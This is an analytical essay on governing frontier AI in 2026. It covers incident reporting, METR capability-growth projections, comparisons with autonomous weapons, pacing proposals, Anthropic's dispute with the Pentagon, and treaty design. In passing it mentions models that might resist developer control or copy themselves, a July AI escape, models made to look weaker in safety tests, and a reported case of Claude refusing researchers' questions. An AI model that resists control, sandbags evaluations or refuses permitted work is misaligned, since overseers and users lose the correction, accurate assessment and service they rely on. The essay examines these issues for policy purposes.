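Libya and Gaza weaken the case for simply waiting for evidence before limiting frontier AI. The wars there produced plenty of evidence about autonomous weapons and targeting software, but armies and manufacturers kept the most important records. Frontier AI companies likewise hold the logs of what their models did and which safety tests the models failed. Waiting is reasonable only if someone requires the companies to share that evidence, so a duty to report incidents should come before most other limits.

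Governments also have less reason to wait on some risks than on others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have managed new technologies best when they already understood how the harm comes about, and worst when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability. Security agencies already understand how an attacker breaks into a hospital's computers, even if the attacker is now an AI agent, but they know much less about how a model might resist its developer's control. A government could limit the use of AI for break-ins now and require research and disclosure on loss of control.

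### What two years could mean for AI

The expert group has until November 2028 to produce an instrument. The "time horizon", a measure from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, gives a sense of how much frontier AI could change by then. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the AI time horizon had doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires success 80 percent of the time.

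If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 24/*d* in two years. The last column of the table starts from a 16-hour task and assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11 times | About 170 hours, or a month of work |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | 1,024 hours, or six months of work |

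If the doubling time is METR's 89 days, growth over the two years would be nearly 300-fold, so the result depends heavily on which trend continues. The group will meet for 20 days in those two years. If each doubling takes four months, that is just over three days of meetings per doubling.

The starting point is uncertain as well. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figures of 170 and 1,024 hours are therefore projections from the edge of what METR can measure. Progress could also slow, for instance if companies pause training more often, as OpenAI did after the July break-in.

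Task length does not measure danger either. A model that helps someone make a poison in ten minutes is dangerous, even though one that can do a month of accounting may be harmless. A drone recognises a truck in a fraction of a second, but it can kill a family if it chooses the wrong one. The risk depends on what a system can reach, who uses it, which safeguards it has and how often it fails.

The calculation still matters for drafting, because a rule that names today's models or describes exactly what they can do could be badly out of date before the expert group finishes its work. Limits on frontier AI need a way to change without a new treaty each time.

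### How frontier AI differs from autonomous weapons

Frontier AI is easier to limit than autonomous weapons in some respects, mainly because building it still requires enormous resources.

| | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Almost 24 countries made loitering munitions by mid-2022, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones | A small number of companies, with the leaders in the United States and China |
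| Visibility of inputs | A guidance module can cost $50 and fit in a hand | Training the largest models takes data centres that can use about a gigawatt of power |
| Civilian use | None for the weapon, many for its chips and recognition software | Most of its use |
| Checking a limit | A software update can change who chooses the target | Inspectors could estimate computing power, but would find it harder to establish what a model can do |

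*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that a manufacturing bottleneck might one day help to verify limits on autonomous weapons, though it was unclear whether hardware checks would work. The war in Ukraine has made such a bottleneck less likely, since both sides can build autonomous drones from cheap parts with many civilian uses. A large data centre is much harder to hide than those parts. Finke reports that the fastest one to date took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take a year.

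*Social Control of Technological Risks* partly attributes the good safety record of nuclear power and civil aviation to a similar concentration. Relatively few facilities determine the risk, and technically competent organisations run them, so inspectors know where to look. The risk from training frontier models also depends on relatively few facilities. After the July escape, it is less certain that the companies are competent enough.

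The advantage may not last. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and methods that are very expensive this year may be affordable for many developers a few years later. Running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it did. Inspectors can see a data centre in satellite images, but they cannot tell from them whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

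Civilian use makes frontier AI harder to limit. A ban on weapons that target people would not affect hospitals and schools, but a cap on training could delay tools they want. Each new customer also has a reason to oppose a cap. But companies that depend on civilian sales have to follow the rules of the countries where they sell. A government can bar a developer that ignores its safety rules from selling to its businesses, but it can't use market access to limit a foreign army's drones.

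### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong means of enforcement. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. Their examples of possible red lines included weapons that kill without meaningful human control and AI systems that copy themselves.

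The call's deadline gave governments 15 months, about as long as the landmine treaty took, but the subject was much wider and an agreement needed the United States and China from the start. No such agreement was in sight by late November 2026. The call identified dangers that governments could prohibit before they became common, but it could not give any government a reason to sign by the deadline.

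In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the public strongly supported it. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. Unlike the red lines call, this letter gave conditions for lifting the ban, but it did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed.

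On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a more cautious request in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted by Willison (2026). Willison counted 1,324 employee signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The AI blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

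*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories asked for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, not for a slowdown itself. This is sensible preparation, because a government that wants to enforce a limit in a crisis will need to have the tools already. But having the tools does not settle who will decide when to use them. The Geneva talks have a similar gap, since the expert group is drafting an instrument that states have not committed to adopt.

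The statement addressed what Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the July break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace in improving AI capabilities. The Indian Express sets out his three steps:

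1. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted companies to start voluntarily because passing laws takes time. The permanent evaluators are the most useful part of the plan because they address a weakness of the weapons talks, where outsiders could not check what armies' software did. The evaluators could see changes to a model during training, before anyone sold it.

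Amodei's plan is weaker on China. He wants to deny it advanced chips and prevent it from overtaking the United States while the democracies slow down. That may be prudent for the United States, but it gives China little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards remain "woefully inadequate" and that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. Even if those standards were adequate, Amodei could not impose them on a competitor, which is a good reason for him to ask for a law.

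The United States and China have made a smaller start. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments planned the next exchange for November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped the two countries would also share methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment" in command of the technology.

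An incident channel would let the US and China notify each other of serious AI incidents without limiting what either country builds. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. If so, a duty to report incidents is a better first goal than a cap on AI development.

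### Anthropic's contract limits and the Pentagon

Without a law, a company can still set its own limits on how customers use its models, as Anthropic tried to do with the US military. It loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a court opinion. Hiebert describes the weapons limit as meant to last only until Anthropic's models could reliably avoid attacking civilians or friendly soldiers.

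In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Hegseth formally decided on 3 March that Claude was a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

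The Pentagon's argument was reasonable, because a commander does not want software that might refuse to work during an operation, and many people would rather have an elected government than a private company decide how to fight. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms.

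In August a federal district court in California ruled against the Pentagon under a law that applies only if the supplier has a bad motive. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchasing. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but said the decision depended on what the company did, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

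On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

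The dispute has shown that one company's rule can do little to limit military use of AI, whatever the courts decide. Hiebert writes that the Pentagon reached a replacement deal with OpenAI on 27 February, the day after Anthropic refused. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure. Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher whom Hiebert quotes, feared "a race to the bottom" if the military rewards the first company that gives way. The military reportedly still used Claude in the war in Iran hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, because a targeting platform depended on it.

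OpenAI's agreement had a different kind of limit. The company said it would provide its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could build them into a weapon or sensor. This could keep a model out of a drone that has lost its radio link. It would not stop officers from using the model to draw up a list of targets, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender.

A supplier that cannot see what the military does with its model will find a contractual ban hard to enforce and must rely on the customer's promise. But in its September ruling, the court treated Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into Claude as part of the reason the Pentagon could reasonably exclude it. A company that can enforce its limits may therefore lose the contract.

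A law would avoid much of this problem because it would bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, and "any lawful use" would no longer include what the law forbids. That phrase now offers little protection against autonomous weapons, since US policy permits them after a review. Company rules can delay a government and show what it wants to do, but they are a poor substitute for limits that apply to every supplier.

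### Rules that make delay less rewarding

Under the consensus rule in Geneva, a state that opposes limits gets what it wants for as long as the talks continue, whether or not it is delaying on purpose. People who design limits on frontier AI could change the incentive this creates.

An interim moratorium would put limits in place while states negotiate the details. Finke proposes one in which NATO members and China would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. He contrasts this with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties first agreed to study the problem and added binding limits later. Ozone loss was slow enough to allow that, but he thinks AI is moving too fast.

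Finke's agreement would run for five years. If the parties could not then agree on conditions, they could extend it by two years or end it. A state that wanted to lift the cap would have a reason to block agreement near the end, and companies that expected the cap to lapse could prepare to expand immediately. Keeping the cap until the parties agreed to lift it would remove this incentive, but fewer states would sign. States must also agree to a moratorium in the first place, and they never agreed to the one the UN rapporteur called for in 2013. A narrow moratorium on something that no company yet sells has the best chance of being agreed.

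Thresholds that trigger duties do not require anyone to predict when a danger will arrive. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Because these duties already exist, the developer cannot gain by prolonging a debate about its new model.

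A fixed threshold for computing power can become outdated as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI even under a cap. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as copying itself or carrying out a serious cyberattack, is closer to the danger. But nobody has defined these abilities well enough to prevent cheating, and developers have an incentive to make their models look weaker in tests. A computing power threshold could be the first trigger, and evaluators inside the company could then check what the model can do.

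A fixed end date helps only if missing it has a consequence. States faced no penalty for missing their preferred date of 2025 for the elements on autonomous weapons, and the November conference left no prospect of meeting Guterres's deadline at the end of 2026. The same could happen in 2028. States could agree in advance that if they miss a deadline, a draft will apply provisionally or the talks will move to a forum that votes by majority.

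Treaties have used end dates for longer. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons was set to last 15 years. Its later successor, New START, was extended for five years in 2021, days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since lapsed. Finke would also let a state leave his agreement with four months' notice if, for instance, a country outside it began to catch up. He bases that period on the shortest time taken to build a large data centre. At the faster rate in the earlier calculation, one doubling takes four months, so with a much longer notice period, members could fall behind before they were free to respond.

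Whether an agreement can work without every major power depends on which ones are missing. The landmine treaty protected people in many countries even without the United States, Russia and China, because its members had mines to destroy. A cap on frontier training without the United States or China would leave one of the two leading developers unrestricted and give the other a strong reason to withdraw. But a cap could probably work without countries that are years behind, as Finke assumes, if its members tracked where the chips went.

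Other countries could still influence the outcome. Hiebert urges middle powers to write a code of conduct for military AI and preserve it until the great powers see its value. He notes that more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a text at a 2024 summit on military AI, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the next one, and the United States and China both refused. The great powers may therefore take a long time to adopt a voluntary code. For civilian AI, a group of countries with a large market could act sooner by requiring safety tests of every model sold there, including models made outside the group.

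Even an agreement that includes both leading powers need not give every member a veto. Finke suggests that a specified group of members could approve the next stage on its own. The United States and China would probably insist on being in that group, but neither would have to wait for all 128 parties to a convention. They could start with a duty to report serious incidents, which would restrict them less than a cap and produce some of the evidence they need to decide on one.
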